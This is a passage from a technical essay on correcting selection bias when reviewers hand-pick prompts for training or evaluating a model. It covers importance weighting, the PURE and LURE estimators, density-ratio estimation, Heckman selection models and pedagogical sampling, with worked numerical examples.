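The proof needs pₜ to be above zero and to be the real chance of heads. The algorithm may set pₜ using past labels and the current model's answer to xₜ, so it can sample more often where a failure seems likely. However, the coin flip must not depend on the label yₜ, which the algorithm does not have yet. A reviewer who already knows the right answer could easily break this rule. Suppose they flip the coin with p = 0.1 but also keep every failure they notice after tails. If they notice them all, each failure has a real chance of 1 of being kept but a recorded chance of 0.1, so the estimated failure rate is ten times too high.

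The four groups illustrate the effect of the weights. If the learner labels every input that arrives from the third group, where the learner's boundary is, and one in ten of the others, it labels about 145 out of 1,000 inputs: 50 from the third group and 95 from the rest, including 5 from the second group.

| | Threshold in the third group | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected mistakes among the 145 labels | 5 | 25 |
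| Unweighted error | 3.4% | 17.2% |
| Weighted error | 5.0% | 2.5% |

Without weights, the learner still ranks the worse threshold higher, so having labels from the group it used to miss is not enough. Weighting counts each of the five mistakes in the second group ten times, which puts the thresholds in the right order.

The weighted errors fall in that order on average, but the number of labels from the second group varies from run to run, and in about one run in eight the worse threshold still has the lower weighted error. A random sample of 145 labels would do about as well. With ten times as many inputs, the weighted comparison picks the worse threshold less than once in a thousand runs.

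### What the floor costs

How far off a single estimate can be depends on the smallest selection probabilities. Given the input and its label, each term in the sum equals ℓ/p with probability p and zero otherwise, so its variance is ℓ² × (1/p − 1). If the model gets the input wrong, with a loss of 1, the variance is 9 at p = 0.1 and 99 at p = 0.01. At p = 0.001, one mistake that happens to be selected can add as much to the estimate as a thousand mistakes on inputs that the learner always labels.

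Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford therefore keep every probability above a floor, p_min. For a finite class of hypotheses H, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted loss of every hypothesis is within

(√2 / p_min) × √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / T)

of its true loss. Because the bound holds for all hypotheses at once, it also holds for the one the learner ends up choosing. The distance goes to zero as T grows, so this learner cannot get stuck at 5% as the earlier one did. In the worst case, though, the guarantee takes up to 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary learning, which is 200 times as many for a floor of 0.1. The 2010 analysis by Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues is less pessimistic: its main term grows as 1/√p_min. Lowering the floor from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the first bound by 10 and the main term of the second by only about 3.2. The scheme is still an active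 subject of theory, and *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) gives new bounds for it.

A high floor can also waste labels, because a floor of 0.1 makes the learner label at least a tenth of the examples that arrive, however uninformative they are.

Both groups of researchers also found rules that need no fixed floor. A learner only has to compare hypotheses, so it can safely skip an input on which they all have the same loss. The 2008 rule sets p to the largest difference in loss that any two remaining hypotheses could have on the input. The weighted difference in loss between two of them then never exceeds 1 on any input, which limits the variance.

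The 2010 rule finds the hypothesis with the lowest weighted error so far, and then the best one that gives the new input the opposite label, so it doesn't need a list of remaining hypotheses. If the gap between their errors is small, the algorithm always requests the label. Otherwise, the probability of a request falls as the gap widens and as more inputs arrive. Suppose only the two large groups have labels when an input from the second group arrives. A threshold further to the left would make this input positive without contradicting any label, so the gap is zero and the algorithm requests the label.

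Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford first trained a learner to separate handwritten 3s from 5s. It did about as well as one given every label, while requesting fewer than a third of them. They then ran a simpler version, with a minimum selection probability of 0.1, on five standard datasets, where it requested between 40% and 82% of the labels. On four of these, its error was within one percentage point of the fully labelled learner's. On the fifth, its error was three points lower, a difference of about seven of the 230 test cases. The experiments lack a comparison with a random sample of the same number of labels, which is needed most for the datasets where the learner requested most of the labels.

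They also prove a limit on how many labels any active learner can save. If the best hypothesis has an error of η, getting within ε of that error can require on the order of dη²/ε² labels, where d is the VC dimension. Ordinary learning needs on the order of dη/ε² labels on the same kind of problem. Active learning can therefore reduce the number of labels by a factor of about 1/η at most, which is roughly 26 when the best hypothesis has an error of 3.9%.

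### Drawing from a fixed pool

In many applications the developer has a pool of N unlabelled inputs and can get only M of them labelled. The algorithm draws inputs from the pool one at a time, without replacement, and updates the selection probabilities after each label. Farquhar and colleagues worked out the weights for this case.

The obvious weight is 1/(Nqₘ), where qₘ is the chance that the m-th draw had of coming up at that point. This fails because an input that has left the pool cannot come up again, so later draws represent only what remains. The remedy is to add the losses already known. Writing Lₘ for the loss on the m-th draw, each draw gives the estimate

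aₘ = Lₘ/(Nqₘ) + (1/N) × (L₁ + … + Lₘ₋₁).

To see that it is unbiased, average the first term over the inputs still in the pool:

Σ q(n) × Lₙ/(N × q(n)) = (1/N) × Σ Lₙ, with both sums over the remaining inputs.

Adding the known losses gives the average loss of the whole pool. If the pool is a random sample from deployment, its expected value is R. The plain average of a₁ to a_M is the Plain Unbiased Risk Estimator, or PURE:

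PURE = (1/M) × Σ (1/(Nqₘ) + (M − m)/N) × Lₘ.

When every remaining input is equally likely to be drawn, all draws should count equally, but PURE gives earlier draws more weight. With two draws from a pool of four, the weights are 1.25 and 0.75.

The Levelled Unbiased Risk Estimator, or LURE, removes this imbalance. It multiplies each aₘ by the constant

cₘ = N(N − M) / ((N − m)(N − m + 1))

before averaging. Each aₘ is unbiased and the constants add up to M, so the result is unbiased too. Collecting everything that multiplies each loss gives

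LURE = (1/M) × Σ vₘLₘ, where

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1).

The expected weight is now 1 at every position. When the draws are uniform, or when M = N, every weight is exactly 1. Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE's variance is no higher than PURE's under a mild condition, roughly that the selection rule does not get worse as labels come in.

Take a pool of four inputs with losses 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the true average is 0.25. The learner suspects the first input and draws two, with chances 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the failing input comes first, its LURE weight is

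v₁ = 1 + (2/3) × (1/(4 × 0.7) − 1) = 0.571,

and the estimate is half of that, 0.286. If a correct input comes first, the chances of the other three become 0.7/0.9, 0.1/0.9 and 0.1/0.9. The failing input then has q₂ = 0.778 and v₂ = 1/(3 × 0.778) = 0.429, for an estimate of 0.214.

| Failing input | Probability | Plain average | Weights of 1/(Nq) only | PURE | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn first | 0.700 | 0.5 | 0.179 | 0.304 | 0.286 |
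| Drawn second | 0.233 | 0.5 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.214 |
| Not drawn | 0.067 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected estimate | | 0.467 | 0.163 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The plain average is nearly twice the true value, and the obvious weights overcorrect. PURE and LURE are both unbiased, but LURE varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.073 against 0.090 for PURE. Two uniform random draws would also be unbiased, without any weights, but their standard deviation is 0.25. So when *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses LURE for testing, any advantage over random sampling has to come from lower variance.

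If the selection probabilities are recorded and none is zero, a wrong suspicion about where a model is weak leaves the estimate unbiased but makes it much noisier. Suppose the learner gives the failing input a chance of only 0.1 and each of the others 0.3. LURE's expected value is still 0.25, but the estimate is 0 about 77% of the time and otherwise 1.0 or 1.17, even though a failure rate can't exceed 1. The standard deviation is 0.46, nearly twice that of random sampling.

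### Inputs that can never be chosen

If the rule gives some set I of inputs no chance at all, PURE and LURE have the same expected value:

R − E[(1/N) × Σ Lₙ], with the sum over the inputs in I.

The subtracted term is the shortfall that missing coverage caused in the earlier example. In the pool of four, a rule that never picks the failing input always gives an estimate of 0. A rule that ignores one of the correct inputs causes no bias, because the loss on that input is 0. Someone who sees only the labelled examples cannot tell which case applies.

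Many active learning methods have this defect at every step because they score the inputs and always take the one with the highest score. Farquhar and colleagues suggest two fixes. The first turns the scores into probabilities, so that inputs with higher scores are more likely to be chosen but every input has a chance. In the second, the learner usually follows the scores but, with a small probability ε, ignores them and picks an input uniformly at random. This resembles the safeguard in Owen's lectures.

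The second repair is simple, but most of the labels it collects contribute almost nothing to the estimate. Let N be 10,000 and ε be 0.1. The top-scoring input is chosen with probability about 0.9, so its weight 1/(Nq) is about 0.0001. An input chosen by the uniform draw has a weight of about 10. Nearly all of the estimate comes from the uniform draws, so 100 labels are about as useful for estimation as ten random ones.

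This is close to the worst that can happen with such a floor. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, prove a variance bound for a family of estimators that includes LURE. If every remaining input always has a chance of at least β/N, LURE's variance is at most

(1/(βM)) × N/(N − M + 1) × (average squared loss in the pool).

With β = 0.1, M = 100 and a failure rate of 3.9%, the bound is 0.0039, and the variance under the second repair is almost the same. Turning the scores into selection probabilities usually makes better use of the labels, because inputs with middling scores also get a reasonable chance of being chosen.

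### Choosing in proportion to the loss

Farquhar and colleagues' Theorem 7 identifies the best selection rule for estimating a model's average loss. If losses are never negative, each draw should pick an input with probability proportional to its loss:

q(n) = Lₙ / (sum of the losses still in the pool).

If each remaining input is drawn with probability proportional to its loss, PURE and LURE equal the pool's average loss exactly after any number of draws. For PURE, dividing Lₘ by Nqₘ cancels the loss and leaves the sum of the remaining losses divided by N, whichever input is drawn. Adding the losses from earlier draws, also divided by N, gives the pool average. For example, with losses of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the first draw gives 0.6/(4 × 0.6), 0.2/(4 × 0.2) or 0.1/(4 × 0.1), all equal to 0.25.

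Targeting weak spots is therefore harmless for this purpose, and even ideal, as long as the learner records the probabilities. The recorded probability is the only difference from the earlier case of the reviewer who also keeps only failures, which no weighting could correct.

With 10,000 prompts and 390 failures, the best rule picks each failure with probability 1/390, so a single label gives the exact failure rate, 390/10,000 = 3.9%. But setting that probability requires having already counted the failures. A reviewer who finds a failure by skill doesn't know how likely they were to pick that one.

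Farquhar and colleagues accept that nobody can sample from the optimal distribution in practice, since it requires the labels in advance. The practical version uses predicted losses. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues recommend making each prompt's chance of selection proportional to the root mean square of its predicted loss. For losses of 0 or 1, that is the square root of the predicted failure rate. If the learner knows that the model fails on about 2% of ordinary prompts and 40% of tricky ones, the chances should be proportional to the square roots of those rates. Using the rates themselves is slightly wrong, although it looks like the natural approximation to Theorem 7.

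| Selection rule | Ordinary prompts among the picks | Random draws as precise as 100 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 95% | 100 |
| Proportional to the failure rate | 49% | 100 |
| Proportional to its square root | 81% | 144 |
| The reviewer's mix in the earlier example | 20% | 42 |

Picking prompts in proportion to their failure rate is no more precise overall than random sampling. The precision gained on tricky prompts and the precision lost on ordinary ones cancel exactly, whatever the two failure rates are. Picking in proportion to the square root of the failure rate gives a modest gain. When predictions are this coarse, the best rule favours tricky prompts only moderately.

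Theorem 7 also covers only one fixed model, whereas training compares many. The earlier cautious model, for example, fails on 6.2% of all prompts. If the learner picks only prompts on which the original model failed, with exactly the right probabilities, the estimate for the original model is perfect. But most of the cautious model's failures are on prompts that the original handled well, and the learner never picks those. If the two models' failures are independent within each group, the weighted estimate for the cautious model averages 0.3%. Its estimated failure rate would then be less than a tenth of the original's, even though its true failure rate is higher.

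The square-root rule avoids this because it gives every prompt some chance of being picked. Its estimate for the cautious model is also unbiased, and 100 picks give about the same precision as 90 random draws.

Each small step of training uses the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, rather than the average loss itself. Farquhar and colleagues show that the best selection probabilities for estimating one component of the gradient are proportional to that component's absolute size on each input. With more than one parameter, each has its own best probabilities. For example, when fitting a line through the origin, y = wx, with squared loss, a point at x = 0 and y = 3 has a loss of 9 for every slope w, so it matters a great deal for measuring the average loss. But it has no effect on the choice of slope, so the best rule for the gradient never picks it. A record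 of where a model fails worst may therefore be a poor guide to which examples should train it, and even correct weights can make neural networks slightly worse.

### Reusing the examples for another model

The weighted loss is unbiased even for a type of model that was not used to select the examples. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues present this as an advantage of their method, and it would matter to a developer who wants to train a new model on examples chosen to expose an old one's failures.

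Van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, had a simple linear model choose examples and then trained other models on them with exact weights. In one artificial dataset, two dense clusters lie inside a wide, sparse ring of outliers with misleading labels. With 1,000 inputs available, a model that can draw curved boundaries had an error of 3.7% when trained on the weighted selection and 2.3% when trained on random examples. With 10,000 inputs, the errors were 2.1% and 1.6%. In many runs, a single heavily weighted outlier distorted the boundary. Van Tulder and Loog say that this problem was hard to produce on purpose, so it may be rare in practice.

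Their other, more general objection is that weights restore the right proportions but not the detail missing from the selection. In another artificial dataset, two large groups meet in the middle of a line, and at each end is a tiny group, 1% of the data, with the opposite label to its large neighbour. A linear model cannot classify the tiny groups correctly, so it requests most of its labels near the middle. A more flexible model could learn the tiny groups, but the selection contains few examples of them. If it contains two examples from a tiny group, heavy weights give that group its proper share of the loss, but the model still has only two examples from which to learn where the group begins and ends. At small sample sizes, the flexible model did better with random examples than with the selected ones.

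On four existing datasets, the results varied with the data and the model being trained. Weighted selection sometimes matched or beat random sampling and sometimes did worse. Dropping the weights improved the results in quite a few cases and worsened them in others. Van Tulder and Loog conclude that no active selection method can serve every later model, because every method must under-sample some inputs that a later model may need.

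## Theory of correction when a person's selection rule is unknown

An active learner draws its examples at random and records the probability of each draw, but a person who types prompts into a model has no probabilities to record. Farquhar and colleagues list the conditions that their exact weights require, and a reviewer who probes a model violates all of them.

Calculating the weights requires a fixed pool of inputs and the probability of each pick. Reviewers often write their own prompts, so there is no list of the prompts they could have chosen instead. A reviewer who asks about a rare drug interaction also cannot say whether the chance of asking was one in a thousand or one in a million, and the resulting weights differ by a factor of 1,000. Coverage fails because some inputs never occur to the reviewer, such as prompts in a language they don't speak.

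An active learner may base each choice on the model's earlier answers, as long as it recalculates the selection probabilities after every pick. Reviewers also adapt, but they don't recalculate these probabilities. When a model wrongly refuses a harmless chemistry question, the reviewer may try twenty more, which raises the chance of choosing a chemistry question by an unknown factor. An estimate of the reviewer's habits from last week may therefore be useless this week. The active learner also has to choose an input before it knows the label, whereas a reviewer sees the model's response before deciding whether to keep the example.

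### Keeping only the failures

Suppose a reviewer could try all 10,000 prompts from the earlier example and kept only the failures, 190 on ordinary prompts and 200 on tricky ones. With any weights w₁ and w₂ for the two types, the weighted failure rate is

(190w₁ + 200w₂) / (190w₁ + 200w₂) = 100%.

The true rate of 3.9% depends on the 9,610 successes, which the reviewer threw away.

Weighting by type also fails when the reviewer has a milder version of this habit and keeps every failure but only one success in ten. The training set then contains 390 failures and 961 successes, a failure rate of 28.9%. Weighting the two types back to 95% and 5% lowers this only to 20.4%, because successes are missing within both types. The correct weights depend on the outcome. Weighting each failure by 1 and each success by 10 gives a failure rate of 390/(390 + 9,610) = 3.9%.

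In Cortes and colleagues' formal treatment, an example's weight generally depends on the chance of selecting that input together with that label. If selection ignores the label, the chance depends only on the input, and unlabelled prompts from deployment are enough to estimate it. Otherwise, estimating it also requires the outcomes of the prompts the reviewer did not keep.

A simple log can supply them. In the original version of the example, the reviewer tried 20 ordinary and 80 tricky prompts. Suppose they keep only the expected 32.4 failures but record how many prompts of each type they tried. The failure rates are then 0.4/20 = 2% and 32/80 = 40%, and weighting these by 95% and 5% gives 3.9% again. The reviewer has to log only the number of attempts of each type, but the prompts they try must still be typical of their type.

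Selection on outcome can also teach a model the wrong answer. Suppose a model answers every question about medicines, but 10% of them call for a refusal because of details the model misses. A reviewer who keeps only the failures will keep only examples labeled "refuse". Fine-tuning on these examples could produce a model that refuses all questions about medicines, even though every label is correct. Its failure rate on the topic would then rise from 10% to 90%. Changing the topic's weight would not help, because the training set contains no questions about medicines that the model should answer.

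### Mixing in random prompts

The most dependable repair is to stop relying entirely on the reviewer. Let p(x) be the frequency of an input in deployment and q(x) its frequency among the reviewer's picks. If a share α of the training set consists of random draws from deployment, the importance weight of any input is

p(x) / (αp(x) + (1 − α)q(x)) ≤ p(x) / (αp(x)) = 1/α.

This derivation, from *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018), explains the cap of 10 for a one-tenth share in Owen's lectures. The cap holds for every input and every q, even an unknown one. The share also restores coverage, because everything that occurs in deployment now has some chance of entering the set.

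Suppose the developer replaces 30 of the reviewer's 100 picks with random prompts, and the other 70 keep the 20-to-80 split. Ordinary prompts then make up 42.5% of the set, and their weight falls from 4.75 to 2.24. The weighted estimate becomes as precise as one from about 88 random draws, compared with 42 before. The same work bounds the variance for the worst possible chooser. With these numbers, the estimate from the 100 prompts is never less precise than one from about 29 random draws.

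Even with a cap, calculating the weights requires q. A developer who knows nothing about q can use only the 30 random prompts, which give an unbiased estimate of the average without weights. The reviewer's 70 prompts then don't contribute to the estimate, but they can still show where the model fails.

Including the target distribution in the mixture can increase variance if the chooser was already good. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) recommends including it as good practice, but notes that the resulting variance, while not much above that of random sampling, may be far above that of the best available sampler.

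*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann, 2026) studies a computer that first learns from data where to sample. It separates the ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√n, from the error caused by imperfect learning, and gives guidance on how many draws to take from a fixed, broad distribution for safety. The sampling distribution q is known exactly because the computer draws from a formula. A language model that writes test prompts is partly similar, since it assigns a probability to each text it produces. But the importance weight also requires that text's probability in deployment, which nobody knows.

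### Estimating the weights with a classifier

Developers often have many unlabelled prompts from deployment. They can compare these with the reviewer's picks to estimate the importance weight, which is the density ratio p(x)/q(x), without estimating p or q separately.

One method trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Let g(x) be the classifier's estimate of the probability that prompt x came from the m deployment prompts and not from the reviewer's n. By Bayes' rule, g/(1 − g) = (m/n) × p(x)/q(x), so

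weight = (n/m) × g(x) / (1 − g(x)).

With 1,000 deployment prompts and the reviewer's 100, there are 950 ordinary prompts from deployment and 20 from the reviewer, so an ideal classifier gives ordinary prompts a weight of 0.1 × 950/20 = 4.75, as before. There are 50 tricky prompts from deployment and 80 from the reviewer, so their weight is 0.1 × 50/80 = 0.0625. The method assumes that, given the input, selection does not depend on the label. If the reviewer kept only failures, the classifier would still produce weights, but the weighted failure rate would be 100%.

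Estimated weights contain errors, and Cortes and colleagues examined how these affect the trained model. Their simplest estimate of a selection probability is the share of a type's deployment prompts that entered the training set, which is 20/9,500 for ordinary prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, all such estimates are within

√((ln(2m′) + ln(1/δ)) / n₀)

of the true probabilities. Here m′ is the number of types in the training set, and n₀ is roughly the number of deployment prompts of the rarest type. For a family of learning algorithms that includes ridge regression, the extra loss from using estimated weights is at most a constant times B² times this quantity, where B is one divided by the smallest selection probability.

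In the example, m′ is 2 and n₀ is 500. For δ = 5%, the estimates are within 0.094 of the true probabilities, but the probability that reviewers choose an ordinary prompt is only 0.002. B is 475, so B² is about 226,000, and the bound guarantees nothing. It still helps identify when estimated weights become unreliable, which happens when reviewers hardly ever choose some kind of prompt or when a kind is too rare in deployment for an accurate count.

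The method did better in practice than this bound suggests. Cortes and colleagues drew biased training samples from nine standard datasets. Weights based on counts within clusters of similar inputs reduced the error on all nine. A rival method, kernel mean matching, weights the training set so that its average features match those of deployment. It reduced the error on five datasets and increased it on four. The conditions favoured correction, because selection depended only on the inputs and the researchers used selection rules for which exact weights made a large difference.

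Classifiers have more trouble estimating density ratios when the chosen inputs are very different from the deployment inputs. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) explains why with a one-dimensional example in which the two sets follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −m and m. If m is 4, 100 samples from each will almost certainly fall on opposite sides of zero. A simple classifier can then separate them perfectly, and training pushes its estimated ratios towards zero and infinity, although the true ratio is finite everywhere. The number of samples needed to avoid this grows exponentially with m².

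In the experiments of *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020), a classifier typically worked well when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, was below about 20. With m = 4, the divergence is 32. When the distributions were far apart, the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) reports this problem in a test on real text. The paper adjusts the confidence scores of language-model judges for a new source of text. In a constructed case where the assumptions held, estimated weights reduced the scores' average squared error from 0.324 to about 0.26, as good as ideal weights. With real sources, the classifier could typically tell the two sources apart perfectly. After clipping, which limits extreme weights, the weights were almost uniform, and the error was 0.362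 with or without them.

The effective sample size in that test was 23.9 out of 24. A figure that high normally means the data needed little correction, but here it meant the correction had no effect. I expect reviewers' prompts to cause the same problem, since people probably write differently when they are trying to break a model.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, stabilise the density ratio estimate by randomly mixing the unlabelled data. They estimate the ratio of the deployment density to the density of a mixture of deployment and chosen inputs, then convert the result into an ordinary density ratio. The ratio to the mixture cannot exceed 1/α, where α is the share of deployment inputs in the mixture. The method needs many unlabelled prompts but no extra labels, so it cannot replace missing labels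 for a kind of prompt that the reviewer never tried.

### Weights by category

Survey researchers correct unrepresentative samples by post-stratification. They divide people into categories and weight each category by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The weights of 4.75 and 0.0625 in the 10,000-prompt example are calculated this way. The method requires the chosen examples in each category to represent that category. This holds if every member of a category has the same chance of selection, which Cortes and colleagues call the clustering assumption.

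Reviewers often sort their findings by failure type, such as needless refusals or invented facts. A prompt that the model handled well has no failure type, so weighting by type can restore the mix of failures but not the failure rate. In the example, 49% of deployment failures are on ordinary prompts, but only about 1% of the reviewer's are. Weighting failures on ordinary prompts by about 39 and the others by 0.52 would restore the mix. The 49% figure has to come from a random sample of real use, because user complaints are also a selected sample.

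Finer categories make the assumption more believable and can reveal missing coverage. In the earlier case, all 20 ordinary picks had looked suspicious, the model failed on 10% of such prompts, and the two original categories gave an estimate of 11.5%. Suppose 950 of the 9,500 ordinary prompts look suspicious. Putting them in a third category shows that the reviewer tried none of the other 8,550 ordinary prompts. The known failures are then 95 suspicious-looking prompts and 200 tricky ones. Without further assumptions, the overall failure rate could be anything from 3.0% to 88%.

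A modest assumption narrows this range a great deal. If the other ordinary prompts fail no more often than the suspicious-looking ones, the overall rate is between 3.0% and 11.5%. This is less precise than a single number, but a developer can defend it. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) develops a similar approach for language models, using an assumed strength for the unrecorded factor to bound performance.

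### A model of the selection itself

Economists have long dealt with selection on outcome. For example, they can observe the wages of people who work, but not what others would earn if they worked. Cortes and colleagues credit Heckman (1979) with the pioneering work on correcting for this selection. His approach uses one equation for the outcome and another for the selection.

Suppose the outcome is how severe a failure is. The equations are

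severity = β·x + u

keep the example if γ·z + v > 0,

where x and z are recorded features of the prompt, and u and v stand for everything unrecorded. If the reviewer notices something alarming that the features miss, u and v are both high. Assume that u and v follow a joint bell curve, in which u has standard deviation σ, v has standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. The average severity of the kept examples is then

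β·x + ρσ × φ(γ·z)/Φ(γ·z),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to its left. The second term is the selection bias. With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1, it is 0.40 for a prompt that the reviewer had a 50% chance of keeping, but 1.19 for one with a 2.3% chance. A prompt that the reviewer was unlikely to keep must have had something unusual about it.

To apply the correction, an analyst first estimates γ from the kept and discarded prompts, then calculates the ratio φ/Φ for each kept prompt and adds it to the severity equation as a feature. This requires a log of the discarded prompts and their features, but not their severity.

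The method also works much better when some factor affects selection but not severity. A developer could create one by randomly varying how many examples each reviewer may keep. Without such a factor, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumed bell curves, which nobody can check from the kept examples alone. The method also gives no information about prompts that no reviewer thought of trying.

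### What a choice reveals

The methods so far try to undo the effect of the reviewer's choices, but the choices can also be informative. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a teacher explaining what an even number is. Random draws would produce {2, 2, 2} just as often as {2, 18, 202}, but a teacher would choose the second. A learner who knows this can draw a conclusion from the choice itself.

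Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, distinguish three ways in which examples can arise. In weak sampling, somebody picks an input at random and then labels it. In strong sampling, they pick at random from the inputs that belong to the concept. In pedagogical sampling, a teacher picks examples d that make the learner believe the right hypothesis h:

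P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α.

The exponent α, unrelated to the random share above, measures how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. Shafto and colleagues set it to 1.

Suppose a model has a fault that affects either all medical questions or only those about doses, and that half of all medical questions are about doses. Both possibilities are equally likely at first. A reviewer then reports one failure, on a dose question. How likely is it that the fault affects only dose questions?

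| Assumption about the reviewer | Probability that only dose questions are affected |
|---|---|
| Tested a random prompt (weak sampling) | 50% |
| Reported a random failure (strong sampling) | 67% |
| Chose a failure to teach a learner who assumes strong sampling | 80% |
| Chose a failure to teach a learner who fully expects teaching | 100% |

Under weak sampling, a dose question is equally likely to turn up and fail in both cases, so the report does not favour either. Under strong sampling, a random failure is certain to be about a dose if only dose questions are affected, and has a 50% chance of being about a dose otherwise. If both cases start out equally likely, one dose failure raises the probability that only dose questions are affected to 1/(1 + 0.5) = 67%. Each further dose failure doubles the odds, so after four in total they are 16 to 1. This preference for the smaller hypothesis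 is called the size principle.

In the third row, suppose the teacher knows that all medical questions are affected. A learner who assumes strong sampling would give this hypothesis a probability of 1/3 after a dose failure, but would be certain of it after any other medical failure. The teacher therefore shows a dose failure with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 1/4. A learner who knows this and sees a dose failure gives a probability of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 80% to the hypothesis that only dose questions are affected. If the teacher adjusts to this learner and the learner anticipates the adjustment, that probability rises to 6/7. Repeating the process raises it to 8/9 and then towards certainty.

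But the reviewer might be a pharmacist who tests only dose questions. A dose failure is then equally likely in both cases, so the correct probability is still 50% after four failures. A learner who assumed the reviewer chose examples to teach would wrongly be certain.

People also draw different conclusions depending on how they think the examples were chosen. Shafto and colleagues showed 84 people three lines from a category whose members vary in length, then asked how likely other lines were to belong. They told some participants, sometimes falsely, that a teacher had chosen the examples, and told others, also sometimes falsely, that the examples were random. Participants drew the narrowest conclusions when they saw random examples but believed a teacher had chosen them.

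Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples is closest to weak sampling, because the loss measures how well the model's answers match the labels and doesn't account for a person having chosen the inputs. This wastes information if the reviewer is a good teacher, but it avoids the pharmacist problem.

### Wrongly assuming a teacher

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to mistake a teacher for someone who is not teaching, or the reverse. They studied a robot that learns a goal from a person's behaviour. A literal human just pursues the goal, and a literal robot assumes the person is doing so. A pedagogic human acts to inform the literal robot about the goal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is doing that.

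Let U(human, robot) be the payoff that both of them share. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic).

The proof takes one step for each inequality. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human, so it does at least as well with that human as the literal robot does. When the robot is literal, the pedagogic human improves on the literal human. The literal robot is the best response to a literal human, so the pedagogic robot can do no better with that human. Therefore, on any task, a robot that wrongly assumes the human is teaching does no better than one that fails to recognize a human who is.

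They then used data from an experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of them dangerous. Half of the task's versions asked people only to score points, and the rest also rewarded them for helping a later learner. Assuming that people were teaching when they were not was clearly worse than the opposite mistake. Surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the dangerous colours at least as accurately as the robot that expected teaching, although the difference was not statistically significant.

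One reason is that people vary. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70.0% of the would-be teachers. In simulations with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, still higher than the literal robot's. Other differences between real people and the model must account for the rest.

Milli and Dragan also show that a more accurate model of the person can make the robot's conclusions worse. In their small constructed example, one model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does. But the joint posterior probability of the true goals is 0.125 under the more accurate model and 0.148 under the less accurate one. Predicting more accurately what reviewers will try next therefore does not guarantee a better correction.

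The theorem favours treating reviewers' examples literally, but its second inequality assumes that the human's examples help a literal learner. If the shared payoff is average performance in deployment, that assumption failed for the 10,000 prompts. With enough random prompts, unweighted training would keep the original model, but the reviewer's 100 led it to the cautious model, which fails more often. A reviewer who sincerely tries to help can therefore choose examples that serve the actual learner worse than random ones would.

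### Average performance and costly failures

Importance weights restore average performance, which may not be what the reviewer is trying to improve. If failures on tricky prompts expose people's medical records, for example, a developer might gladly accept more needless refusals to avoid them. The objective is then the average of cost times loss, and each example's weight becomes

importance weight × cost of a failure.

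Cortes and colleagues note that weighted training can also account for some errors being worse than others, which is called cost-sensitive learning. Suppose a failure on a tricky prompt is 100 times as bad as one on an ordinary prompt. The weight of a tricky prompt then rises from 0.0625 to 6.25, while the weight of an ordinary prompt stays at 4.75.

| | Original model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
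| Failures on ordinary prompts | 190 | 570 |
| Failures on tricky prompts | 200 | 50 |
| Total failures | 390 | 620 |
| Total cost, with tricky failures counted 100 times | 20,190 | 5,570 |

The cautious model is now far better. Training on the reviewer's picks without any weights would also have chosen it, because the mix of picks happened to count one tricky failure as much as 76 ordinary ones, which is close to 100. Importance weights alone would have removed this helpful but accidental emphasis and favoured the original model. A developer who corrects for frequency therefore also has to deliberately weight failures by how serious they are.

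The reviewer's sample also suits the new objective much better, because it consists mostly of tricky prompts and tricky failures now account for most of the loss. With weights of 4.75 and 6.25, its effective sample size is 99 out of 100, up from 22 when the aim was average performance.

The cost factor can be a rough estimate in this example, since 100 is far above the break-even value of about 2.5. But if tricky prompts made up less than about 0.13% of deployment instead of 5%, the extra failures on ordinary prompts would outweigh the benefit, and the original model would be the better choice even with a cost factor of 100.

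## Experiments on how people choose examples

Knowing how people usually choose examples would help a developer who has to guess a reviewer's selection rule. Most of the evidence comes from simple teaching tasks, where the experimenters know the smallest set of examples that is enough to teach the learner and can compare people's choices with it.

### Dividing the work between a person and an algorithm

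*The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training* (Suh, Zhu and Amershi, 2016) compares three ways of training a classifier. In human-led training, a person picks and labels every example and decides when to stop. In computer-led training, an active learner picks the examples and the person only labels them. In mixed training, the person goes first and may give as many examples as the teaching dimension, which is the number a perfect teacher needs for the hardest target. An active learner then requests any further labels needed.

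The number of labels also depends on the teacher. An optimal teacher gives the smallest possible teaching set. A seed teacher falls short of that but gives at least one positive example from every region of positives. Suh and colleagues call everyone else a naive teacher, and assume that even naive teachers label correctly. In the worst case, training takes this many labels:

| | Optimal teacher | Seed teacher | Naive teacher |
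|---|---|---|---|
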